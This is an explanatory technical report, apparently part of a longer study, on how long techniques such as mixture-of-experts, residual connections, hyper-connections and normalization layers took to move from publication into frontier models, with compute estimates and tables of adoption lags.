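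$$6 \times 37\ \text{billion} \times 14.8\ \text{trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train on the same data, 18 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. This overstates the advantage of mixture-of-experts, because a dense model that large would probably also be better. Mixture-of-experts also doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the parameters. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one.

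### From 1991 to Llama 4

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. Their mixture was the whole model, and it saved no computation because every expert contributed to every answer. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers within a deeper network and suggested making the selection of experts sparse.

Shazeer and colleagues made mixture-of-experts sparse in January 2017, at sizes of up to 137 billion parameters. They put the expert layer between two LSTM layers. On a standard language-modelling test, even the version that needed the least computation beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with 6 percent of the computation. It used 13 percent of the earlier model's chip time (16 chips for 15 hours, against 32 chips for 59 hours). The chip-time share is higher partly because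 the 6 percent figure leaves out some calculations, and partly because the chips ran at lower speed on the sparse model.

By one reading the lag was zero, because a mixture-of-experts model led its benchmark on the day the paper came out. But the large general-purpose models that followed, such as GPT-3, were dense Transformers, and researchers had to show again that experts were useful in the new design. In June 2020, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presented a translation model with 600 billion parameters. Switch followed in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion. In December 2021, *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented a model that beat GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks with about a third of the training energy. This was arguably the first frontier language model with experts, 59 months after the 2017 paper, though *GLaM* still described such models as "not yet common".

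Mixture-of-experts models came into wider use later. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in December 2023, and Google described Gemini 1.5 as one in February 2024. DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is widely claimed to be a mixture-of-experts model too, but this remains unconfirmed, and OpenAI left the architecture out of its report on the model. If the claims are right, the technique took 74 months to get from the 2017 paper to GPT-4, compared with 85 months to Gemini 1.5.

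Developers of closed models seldom describe their layers, so it is hard to say how common mixture-of-experts is among the frontier models of 2026. lambpetros, using public documents up to December 2025, found both dense and mixture-of-experts families at the frontier. Mixture-of-experts is clearly a normal choice by now, but there isn't enough public evidence to establish that most frontier models use it.

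The proportions of these models also changed along the way:

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard's translation model | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
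| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% |

Early mixture-of-experts models had enormous numbers of parameters but did very little calculation for their size. Fedus and colleagues found that this had a drawback after fine-tuning. Their Switch-C model predicted text about as well as the smaller Switch-XXL, which did several times as much calculation per token, but after fine-tuning Switch-C scored 87.7 on a question-answering test and Switch-XXL scored 89.6. Later developers used far lower ratios of parameters to calculation.

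### Why developers stayed with dense models

Experts usually sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back at every expert layer. Whether this is practical depends on how many multiplications an expert does for each number sent. An expert with input width $d$ and inner width $m$ does about $2dm$ multiplications, and the network between the chips carries $2d$ numbers, $d$ each way, so the expert does about $m$ multiplications per number. Shazeer and colleagues pointed out that a cluster of graphics processors might calculate thousands of times faster than it could communicate, so $m$ had to be in the thousands too.

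Splitting the tokens also gives each expert a small batch, and chips process small batches inefficiently. If a batch has $b$ tokens and each goes to $k$ of $n$ experts, an expert gets about $kb/n$ of them. GLaM sends each token to 2 of 64 experts, so it has to process 3,200 tokens at once for each expert to get about 100. Batches that large are easy to arrange in training, but serving users in such batches takes a lot of traffic, which few language models had before chatbots became popular.

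The software was also missing. Lepikhin and colleagues complained that common frameworks had poor support for splitting one model over many chips, and that changing the design meant reworking the communication between the chips. They extended Google's compiler, which translates a model's code into instructions for the chips, to split models automatically.

Unstable training was probably the most serious obstacle, because it could ruin an expensive run. The router uses exponentials, which magnify rounding errors. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, give an example with ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 128.5 rounds to 128, and the probability of the top choice falls from 0.142 to 0.091. Zoph and colleagues trained the same mid-sized sparse model six times, and two of the runs were unstable. They had picked this size because smaller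 models hardly ever failed and larger ones cost too much to train repeatedly. It was easy to find fixes that stopped the failures, but most of them made the model worse. One that did not was the router z-loss, which penalizes large scores:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_{b,j}}\Big)^2$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens and $h_{b,j}$ is the score of expert $j$ for token $b$. All three runs with it were stable, and quality rose slightly. Three runs are not many, but the team went on to train a model with 269 billion parameters this way.

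Mixture-of-experts models were disappointing at first when fine-tuned. Switch-XXL predicted text better than T5, the dense model it was built to beat, but scored 87.5 against T5's 89.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, though it had also trained on only about half as much text. Zoph and colleagues traced much of the trouble to overfitting. Their sparse model did worse than a dense one on a task with 250 training examples but clearly better on a task with over 100,000. Sparse models also needed smaller batches and higher learning rates, so a team that reused its dense settings could easily conclude that experts did not help. With better settings, their 269-billion-parameter model set records on several fine-tuning benchmarks. Fine-tuning also became less of an obstacle because GPT-3 had made it normal to give a model a few examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it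 for each task. Du and colleagues tested GLaM this way.

Mixture-of-experts models still needed a lot of memory. Fedus and colleagues tried to avoid this through distillation, training small dense models to imitate the large sparse ones, but the small models kept only about 30 percent of the large models' improvement.

Meanwhile, dense models kept getting better as they grew. Drawing on earlier literature, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at about a factor of 2 in compute. It also cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which means it doubled about every six months. A laboratory whose training compute grew this fast could get as much from half a year of growth as from adopting mixture-of-experts, without the risk of a failed run. It could also have done both, and Fedus and colleagues measured a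 larger gain, a factor of 4 to 7. Still, this growth helps explain why Meta's engineers could write in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in July 2024, that dense designs were "not the limiting factor".

### Testing, engineering and missing pieces

Testing took up a much larger share of the wait for mixture-of-experts than for LSTMs. Nearly five of the seven years between the 2017 paper and Gemini 1.5 passed before GLaM showed that experts were worth using in a general language model as capable as GPT-3. Much of the engineering also happened in those years, since nobody could run the large tests until the software for them existed. The remaining 26 months, from GLaM to Gemini 1.5, were probably spent mostly on stabilizing training, building serving systems and waiting for a suitable pretraining run.

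Ignorance of mixture-of-experts explains very little of the delay, at least at Google. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper and also worked on GShard, Switch and ST-MoE. Yet PaLM, Google's largest language model of April 2022, was dense. Its engineers must have settled that design well before ST-MoE appeared in February, so PaLM may be better evidence of how long a design stays fixed than of what Google thought of mixture-of-experts by April.

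Both techniques also needed things that their inventors could not supply. LSTMs mainly needed recorded speech and cheap parallel computation. More people working on them in 1998 could have invented the forget gate sooner, but they could not have produced 87,000 hours of voice searches. Mixture-of-experts needed fast links between chips, compilers that could split a model, and enough users to keep all the experts busy. Economists describe similar waits for other technologies, such as the electric motor, which did little for factories until their owners rebuilt them around it.

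### Was it still the same technique?

One could object that these lags are not really adoption lags. Google did not adopt the LSTM of 1997, because voice search used CTC as well, and LSTMs by then normally had a forget gate. Nor does any frontier model contain the mixture of 1991. On this view, part of the supposed wait was continued invention, and the lag should start when the version that people actually used first appeared. The choice of starting point matters enormously:

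| Counting from | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1997 | voice search, September 2015 | 18 years |
| Forget gate, 2000 | voice search | 15 years |
| CTC, 2006 | voice search | 9 years |
| Mixture of experts, 1991 | Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | 33 years |
| Sparse expert layer, January 2017 | Gemini 1.5 | 7 years |
| Switch, January 2021 | Gemini 1.5 | 3 years |
| ST-MoE, February 2022 | Gemini 1.5 | 2 years |

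The objection is correct about the 1991 design. Frontier developers use mixture-of-experts to save computation, but that design ran every expert on every input and so saved none. More hardware or data would not have changed that, so the 33-year figure mostly measures how long it took to think of running only some of the experts on each input.

It is less convincing to say that mixture-of-experts was still being invented after 2017. The sparse layer published that year already had a trained router, a weighted sum over the top $k$ experts and a loss to balance them. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) explains the expert layers of Llama 4 with a diagram of the Switch design, which is the 2017 layer with $k$ set to 1. Work done in between, such as the z-loss and better number formats, made the same layer stable enough to train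 at scale. It seems more natural to count this work as verification and integration than as invention, because a developer who wanted to use the 2017 layer would have had to do it.

The LSTM is an intermediate case. Its memory cell stayed essentially unchanged, and the forget gate is a small addition to it. CTC solved a different problem, so it is best treated as a separate technique that speech recognition also had to wait for. Counting from the forget gate gives a lag of 15 years, which is still far longer than any mixture-of-experts lag counted from 2017 or later.

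## Why did residual connections spread within two years?

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Four researchers at Microsoft published the idea in December 2015, and by October 2017 leading systems for image recognition, speech, translation and the game of Go all used it. Networks using the technique won a public contest around the time it was published. It took a few lines of code to add, and the gain was large enough to see in a short training run. Attempts to replace it since 2024 have had fewer of these advantages. Researchers had to develop hyper-connections, the best documented of these attempts, further before a leading open-weight model used them.

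### Deeper networks that trained worse

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The deeper network made more mistakes, even on the photographs it had trained on, so overfitting could not be the cause.

This is odd, because the 34-layer network could in principle match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. Training didn't find that solution or any other as good. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

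Their fix was to let a small group of layers compute a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$, instead of the whole output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

If a group of layers should ideally leave its input unchanged, training only has to push $F$ towards zero, which is presumably easier than learning to reproduce the input through several layers. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no extra computation, so the comparison was fair. The table gives the share of validation images for which each network's top prediction was wrong.

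| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The usual explanation of why this works concerns gradients. Stacking many residual layers gives

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$$

for an early layer $l$ and a late layer $L$. If each $x$ is a single number and $E$ is the error, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

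The 1 means that part of the gradient reaches the early layer at full strength, however many layers lie between. A plain stack has no such path, so the gradient can vanish on the way, as it did in the recurrent networks that LSTMs improved on. (The formula is exact only if nothing happens after each addition. The 2015 networks replaced negative values with zero at that point.)

Kaiming He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame. Their plain networks already used batch normalization, and the gradients they measured looked healthy. Training for three times as long did not help either. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason to later work. Other laboratories adopted residual connections without waiting for an explanation.

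### A contest win on the day of publication

Residual connections let He and colleagues train a 152-layer network. It used 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of VGG-19, a well-known 19-layer network from the year before. A combination of six residual networks, two of them with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 3.57 percent of the test images, a measure called top-5 error. The 2014 winner's top-5 error was 6.66 percent. A single 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.49 percent on the validation images, lower than any earlier combination of networks, so combining six networks was not the main reason for the win.

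A contest like this does some of the verification that laboratories would otherwise have to do themselves. The organisers kept the answers for 100,000 test images and scored every entry on their own server, which made it hard for entrants to overstate their results, whether by mistake or on purpose. Entries based on residual networks also won four other contests that year, for finding, locating and outlining objects. A contest win does not show which part of a system was responsible, but He and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They replaced VGG-16 with a 101-layer residual network in an otherwise unchanged object detector, and the detector's score on a hard set of everyday scenes rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

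Residual connections had no lag between publication and first frontier use in image recognition, because their inventors had also built the leading system. The same was true of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

The contest win also helps explain why highway networks, a very similar idea, had much less success. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published them in May 2015, seven months earlier. A highway layer computes

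$$y = T(x) \odot H(x) + (1 - T(x)) \odot x$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a gate like those of an LSTM, which sets the balance between the layer's output and its unchanged input. The gates add parameters, and a gate can shut off the direct path altogether, which a residual connection never does.

In He and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the best highway network had 2.3 million parameters and an error rate of 7.54 percent. A residual network with 0.46 million parameters matched that error rate, and one with 110 layers reached 6.43 percent. No one had yet shown that highway networks became more accurate beyond 100 layers. Residual connections had both better results and more publicity, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed to their spread.

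### From images to speech, translation and Go

Google's researchers were the first major rivals to respond. In February 2016, about eleven weeks after the paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues published Inception-ResNet, which added residual connections to Google's image networks. They found that the connections sped up training a lot but improved accuracy only slightly, and they disputed that very deep networks needed them. In March, Kaiming He's team moved the normalization and activation steps so that each addition's output passed unchanged to the next addition, and trained a network of 1,001 layers.

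The technique reached other fields that September. DeepMind used it in WaveNet, which generates speech one audio sample at a time. The best single model in Microsoft's conversational speech recognizer was a residual network. Google's translation system used residual connections between LSTM layers, because its engineers had found that plain stacks worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight.

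| Date | System | Use | Months since December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 152-layer network | image recognition | 0 |
| February 2016 | Inception-ResNet | image recognition | 2 |
| March 2016 | Identity-mapping version | image recognition | 3 |
| August 2016 | DenseNet | image recognition | 8 |
| September 2016 | WaveNet | speech generation | 9 |
| September 2016 | Microsoft's speech system | speech recognition | 9 |
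| September 2016 | Google's translation system | translation | 9 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | translation | 18 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | 22 |

DenseNet uses a related technique that concatenates the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them. The Transformer mattered most in the long run. It has a residual connection around each attention and feed-forward layer, so every language model built on it had the technique from the start.

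### What made the spread so fast?

The contest can explain why image researchers took residual connections seriously at once. It explains much less about their adoption in other fields, because a good score on photographs is weak evidence that a technique will help with translation or Go. Teams in those fields had to run their own tests. For example, DeepMind's researchers compared networks with and without residual connections for AlphaGo Zero, and found that the residual ones improved play by more than 600 Elo points, a large difference in strength. Outside image recognition, the contest probably shortened diffusion time more than verification time.

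Residual connections were also very easy to integrate. They add two arrays of numbers, which every library could already do, and as He and colleagues pointed out, users didn't have to modify their training software. But ease of integration can't be enough by itself to explain the fast spread, because RMSNorm and SwiGLU are about as simple and both took 26 months to reach a known frontier language model.

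Short training runs helped with both verification and waiting. He and colleagues trained on 256 images per step for up to 600,000 steps. One multiply-add is two operations, and training takes about three times as much computation as just running the network, so the 152-layer network needed at most about

$$3 \times 2 \times 11.3\ \text{billion} \times 256 \times 600{,}000 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

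Training the largest LLaMA model took over 50,000 times as much compute as training ResNet-152. Because the best image networks needed so little compute, a laboratory in 2016 could test residual connections at full size instead of guessing from smaller models whether the gain would last. It could also run the test without waiting a year for the next big training run. The gain also appeared on CIFAR-10, in networks with under a million parameters trained on two graphics processors.

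The release of code and weights seems to have mattered less. Kaiming He's team published its trained networks, and Facebook engineers released their own training code in February 2016, which saved image researchers some work. But Google had Inception-ResNet running in its own software that same month, and code for classifying photographs was of little direct use to people building translation systems.

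The size of the benefit seems to have mattered at least as much as any of these. In 2015 researchers in several fields wanted deeper networks but could not train them. Without residual connections, teams were stuck at their current depth, so they had a strong reason to try an easy change quickly. By the 2020s, anyone proposing a replacement had to beat a method that already worked.

### Hyper-connections

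Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed such a replacement at the Chinese company ByteDance in September 2024. A Transformer with ordinary residual connections carries one running sum from layer to layer. Hyper-connections carry $n$ of them, usually four, and let the network learn how to combine them. If the rows of $X_l$ are these $n$ streams,

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

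where $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection.

In the first tests, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters learned 1.8 times as fast with four streams. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using several streams reduced the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) from 2.811 to 2.781, and none of the runs had sudden jumps in loss. With a single stream, the loss was 2.819, slightly worse than with the ordinary design. The benefit depends on having several streams, but the extra streams also make the technique resource-intensive.

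Hyper-connections had a serious problem in larger models. When Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested them at DeepSeek on a 27-billion-parameter model, in *mHC*, the loss jumped at around step 12,000. The ordinary design passes $x_l$ through unchanged, but hyper-connections multiply it by a matrix $B_l$ at every layer. Xie and colleagues found that the product of these matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. In a network with 60 such layers, an average gain of only 14 percent per layer would produce that much amplification.

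Their solution was to require that each $B_l$ contain no negative numbers and that its rows and columns each sum to 1. For two streams, one such matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the values 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4. The streams exchange information but their total stays at 12, and multiplying any number of these matrices gives another of the same kind. The software gets close to this condition by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. The 27-billion-parameter model trained smoothly and beat the ordinary design on all eight benchmarks reported, scoring 51.0 against 43.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, for example.

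Memory traffic was the other obstacle. Using four streams adds little arithmetic, but a chip has to move far more numbers to and from memory. For a layer of width $C$, an ordinary residual connection reads $2C$ numbers and writes $C$ for each token. Unoptimized hyper-connections with four streams read about $21C$ and write about $13C$, or about eleven times as much in total. They also send four times as much data between groups of chips that hold different layers. ByteDance's researchers had already tried to reduce memory traffic. In *Frac-Connections* (March 2025), Zhu, Huang and colleagues split the existing stream into parts instead of adding new ones, which saved memory but kept only part of the benefit.

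DeepSeek's engineers kept the four streams and rewrote the software around them. They wrote kernels that combine several operations, so that data moves to and from memory less often. They discarded many intermediate results and recomputed them later, and rearranged the training schedule so that chips could calculate while data was moving. These changes reduced the extra training time to 6.7 percent.

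### Use in the models of 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that use the constrained version, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its developers put it three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, so this counts as first use in a leading open-weight model. The method still needed more engineering. With four streams, the three matrices have $4^2 + 2 \times 4 = 24$ entries, and a multiplication with so few outputs is poorly suited to a large chip. For very small batches, the engineers had to split the sum into parts. The order of addition affects rounding, so they needed an extra step to make the results repeatable.

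The larger model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is roughly 460 times the compute for the biggest dense test in the ByteDance paper, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. In 2016, laboratories could try residual connections at full scale before deciding whether to adopt them, but nobody could have done that with hyper-connections.

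Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took a different route. Chen (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, writing with 35 colleagues, replaced the running sum with a weighted one:

$$h_t = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i, \qquad \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i} = 1$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of an earlier layer, and layer $t$ learns how much weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ to give it. The weights sum to 1, so the total can't grow just because the network is deep. But the model has to keep all those earlier outputs, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, unless it groups the layers into blocks and keeps one summary per block.

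Chen's team tested the method on a model with 48 billion parameters in March 2026. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026), which uses the method at 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the method's overhead at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization, which may have shortened the time needed to integrate the method.

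| Technique | Published | First use in a leading open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 (constrained version) | up to 21 months |
| Constrained hyper-connections | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | up to 6 months |
| Attention residuals | March 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 months |

In the two shorter lags, companies were using their own inventions. DeepSeek had probably done much of the work before it published, since in December Xie and colleagues already mentioned large in-house training runs. The lag for hyper-connections includes a year or more in which the published design was not safe to use at scale. ByteDance could have used hyper-connections earlier in a closed model without outsiders knowing.

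Researchers are still changing the design. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that models often rely mostly on one stream and hardly mix the streams, and that initializing them differently improves results. In September 2026, *oHC* proposed a different constraint, which allows only rotations.

Other developers have begun to use both replacements. Raschka describes a four-stream constrained design in GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reported using attention residuals in November 2026, eight months after Moonshot's paper. Google's researchers had published their own networks with residual connections about eleven weeks after those connections were introduced. The AliceAI model is far smaller than K3, but its developers still had to recompute some results during training,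 because the simplest version of the full method would have tripled the memory needed for stored results.

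## How did each change of normalization layer spread?

Batch normalization set an image-recognition record in the paper that introduced it, and layer normalization reached a leading translation system within eleven months. RMSNorm and query-key normalization each took more than two years to reach a frontier system. Both offered little benefit to the models of their day. RMSNorm cut a Transformer's training time by about 7 percent, and query-key normalization prevents a failure that first became serious in much larger models.

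| Change | Published | Early use in a leading model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | Google's image network, February 2015 | 0 |
| Layer normalization | July 2016 | Transformer, June 2017 | 11 |
| Normalization before each sub-block | 2017–2018 | GPT-2, February 2019 | up to 20 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 |
| Query-key normalization | October 2020 | ViT-22B (images), February 2023 | 28 |

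### What a normalization layer computes

These layers all divide the numbers inside a network by a measure of their typical size, and most subtract the average first. They differ in which numbers they average over.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, treated each neuron separately and averaged over the batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one training step. If $x_i$ is the neuron's value on example $i$,

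$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the mean and variance over the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so the network can undo the normalization where that helps.

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, averaged over the $H$ neurons of one layer instead, using a single example:

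$$\text{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}(x_j-\mu)^2}$$

RMSNorm leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} x_j^2}}$$

If a layer has the four values (9, 1, 3, 3), with every gain $g_i$ at 1 and every $b_i$ at 0, the mean is 4 and $\sigma$ is 3, so layer normalization gives (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). The root mean square is $\sqrt{100/4} = 5$, so RMSNorm gives (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). Doubling all four inputs changes neither result, but adding 10 to all four changes only the RMSNorm result. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that networks need only the insensitivity to rescaling, and that computing the mean was unnecessary.

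### Batch normalization and the 2015 image networks

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on a version of Google's Inception network. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to classify 72.2 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Adding only batch normalization reduced this to 13.3 million.

Normalization also let the network train at a learning rate five times as high. Without normalization, that rate had pushed the parameters beyond the largest number the computer could represent. With the higher rate and several other adjustments, the network needed 2.1 million steps. The paper's headline claim of 14 times fewer steps combines the effects of all these changes, and the layer alone accounts for a factor of about 2.3. A combination of six such networks had a top-5 error of 4.82 percent on the test images, just below the previous record of 4.94 percent.

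Other laboratories adopted batch normalization within the year. Kaiming He's team at Microsoft used it in the residual networks of December 2015. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, from the same month, extended it to recurrent networks, according to Ba and colleagues. As with residual connections, the gain was large, and any well-equipped laboratory could check it in an ordinary training run.

Batch normalization has lasted better than the original explanation of why it works. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning that each layer's inputs keep changing while the layers before it learn. By 2019, when engineers had been using the method for years, other researchers had proposed different explanations. Zhang and Sennrich mention one of these, that normalization makes the loss vary more smoothly as the parameters change.

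### Layer normalization and the Transformer

Batch normalization makes a network's output for one example depend on the others in its batch, so it works badly when batches are small. It is also awkward in recurrent networks, where it needs separate averages for every time step and has none for the extra steps in a test sentence longer than any in training. Layer normalization avoids both problems. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent model that matched captions to pictures reached its best validation result in 60 percent of the time it took without layer normalization, and an image-generating model converged almost twice as fast. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, batch normalization still did better.

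Early reactions to layer normalization were mixed. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (February 2017), a historical survey, judged that it "has not become as influential" as batch normalization. Translation researchers got conflicting results. *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that it made training much shorter and raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, by 0.8 to 1 point. *The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System* (2017) describes a team that added layer normalization to its software, saw no consistent effect in preliminary tests and left it out of its evaluation.

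The Transformer made these disagreements largely irrelevant. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) put layer normalization after every residual addition, so anyone who adopted the design also adopted layer normalization. Users couldn't easily remove it, either. When Zhang and Sennrich tried to train a translation Transformer without any normalization, training failed and the model scored 0 BLEU. Layer normalization probably spread more because of the Transformer's success than because of the experiments in its own paper.

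### Moving the layer before each sub-block

A Transformer layer has two sub-blocks, attention and the feed-forward network. If $F$ is one of them, the original arrangement, now called Post-LN, and its replacement, Pre-LN, are

$$\text{Post-LN:}\;\; x_{l+1} = \text{LN}\big(x_l + F(x_l)\big) \qquad\quad \text{Pre-LN:}\;\; x_{l+1} = x_l + F\big(\text{LN}(x_l)\big)$$

Post-LN normalizes the running sum after every addition. Pre-LN does not normalize this sum, so the residual connections provide an unbroken direct path through the network.

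Engineers began normalizing the input of each sub-block before anyone had published a good account of why it helps. According to *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019), translation software from 2017 and 2018 already did this. The 20 months in the table are an upper limit because they run from the Transformer paper. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), did not measure the effect of the new placement and covered it in a single sentence, which compared it to the reordering that Kaiming He's team had made in residual networks in 2016.

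A fuller explanation came a year later, when Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, studied warm-up, the practice of starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over the first few thousand steps. Their Post-LN model for German–English translation scored about 34 BLEU with warm-up and 8.45 without it. A Pre-LN model scored about 34 with no warm-up at all, and its ninth checkpoint was nearly as good as its fifteenth would have been under Post-LN. On BERT, a language model from Google, Pre-LN reached in 500,000 updates roughly the loss that Post-LN reached in 700,000. (The sentence reporting this swaps the two names, evidently by mistake.)

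Xiong and colleagues traced the difference to the gradients at the start of training. For the last feed-forward layer of a network with width $d$ and $L$ layers, they proved upper bounds of order

$$d\sqrt{\ln d}\;\;\text{for Post-LN} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\;\;\text{for Pre-LN.}$$

In Pre-LN the running sum grows as more layers add to it, and a normalization layer shrinks the gradient in proportion to the size of its input. A network with $L$ layers therefore scales the gradient by $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is a tenth for 100 layers. In Post-LN the gradient stays large however deep the network is, so a high learning rate at the start can make training fail. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that attention begins by weighting all tokens equally, but measurements on real models with 6 to 14 layers showed the same pattern.

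Pre-LN can reduce quality. Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, had already found that it trains without warm-up on five small translation datasets but gives worse results on a large English–German one. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also describes Post-LN as usually better if training converges. Developers of large models seem to have accepted a possible small loss of quality in return for reliability, which is reasonable when a failed run wastes weeks of computing.

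Researchers also tried to improve on Pre-LN. *NormFormer* (2021) found that the early layers of Pre-LN models receive much larger gradients during pretraining than the later ones, and corrected this with three more normalization steps per layer. These steps added 0.4 percent more parameters and improved models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Sixteen months later, LLaMA still used the simpler arrangement.

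### RMSNorm and its 7 percent

Zhang and Sennrich's range of 7 to 64 percent for RMSNorm's time savings covers very different networks. The top figure comes from a recurrent model that matches captions to images, using a variant of RMSNorm that estimates the root mean square from a sixteenth of the values. On a Transformer, RMSNorm cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 248 seconds to 231, or 6.9 percent, and translation scores stayed within 0.2 BLEU. Savings also varied with the software. On similar recurrent translation models, RMSNorm saved 34 percent in one library, 25 percent in another and 11 percent in a third.

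If the 6.9 percent difference held for the largest LLaMA model, its 21-day training run would have taken about 22.5 days with layer normalization. The real difference was probably smaller, because the computation needed for matrix multiplication grows with the square of a network's width, while the computation needed for normalization grows only linearly.

A gain of a day and a half is a weak reason to change a design that already works. The new layer takes only a few lines of code, but a finished model's parameters were trained with the old one. A team extending an existing model family would also have to check that its learning rates and other settings still work. These objections mostly don't apply to a team designing a new family, which has to choose and test every component anyway.

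Meta's models fit this account. OPT, which Meta released in May 2022, deliberately followed the design of GPT-3 and kept layer normalization. Nine months later LLaMA, a new design, used RMSNorm. DeepMind also adopted RMSNorm in a new family, Gopher. Two companies are not much evidence, and seeing RMSNorm work in Gopher may also have reassured Meta's engineers. But neither company needed new hardware or a new discovery to use RMSNorm, and the paper's code was public from the start.

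### Normalizing queries and keys

In attention, the score between two tokens is the product of a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, divided by the square root of their length $d$. Query-key normalization applies a normalization to both vectors first:

$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad s = \frac{\text{LN}(q) \cdot \text{LN}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

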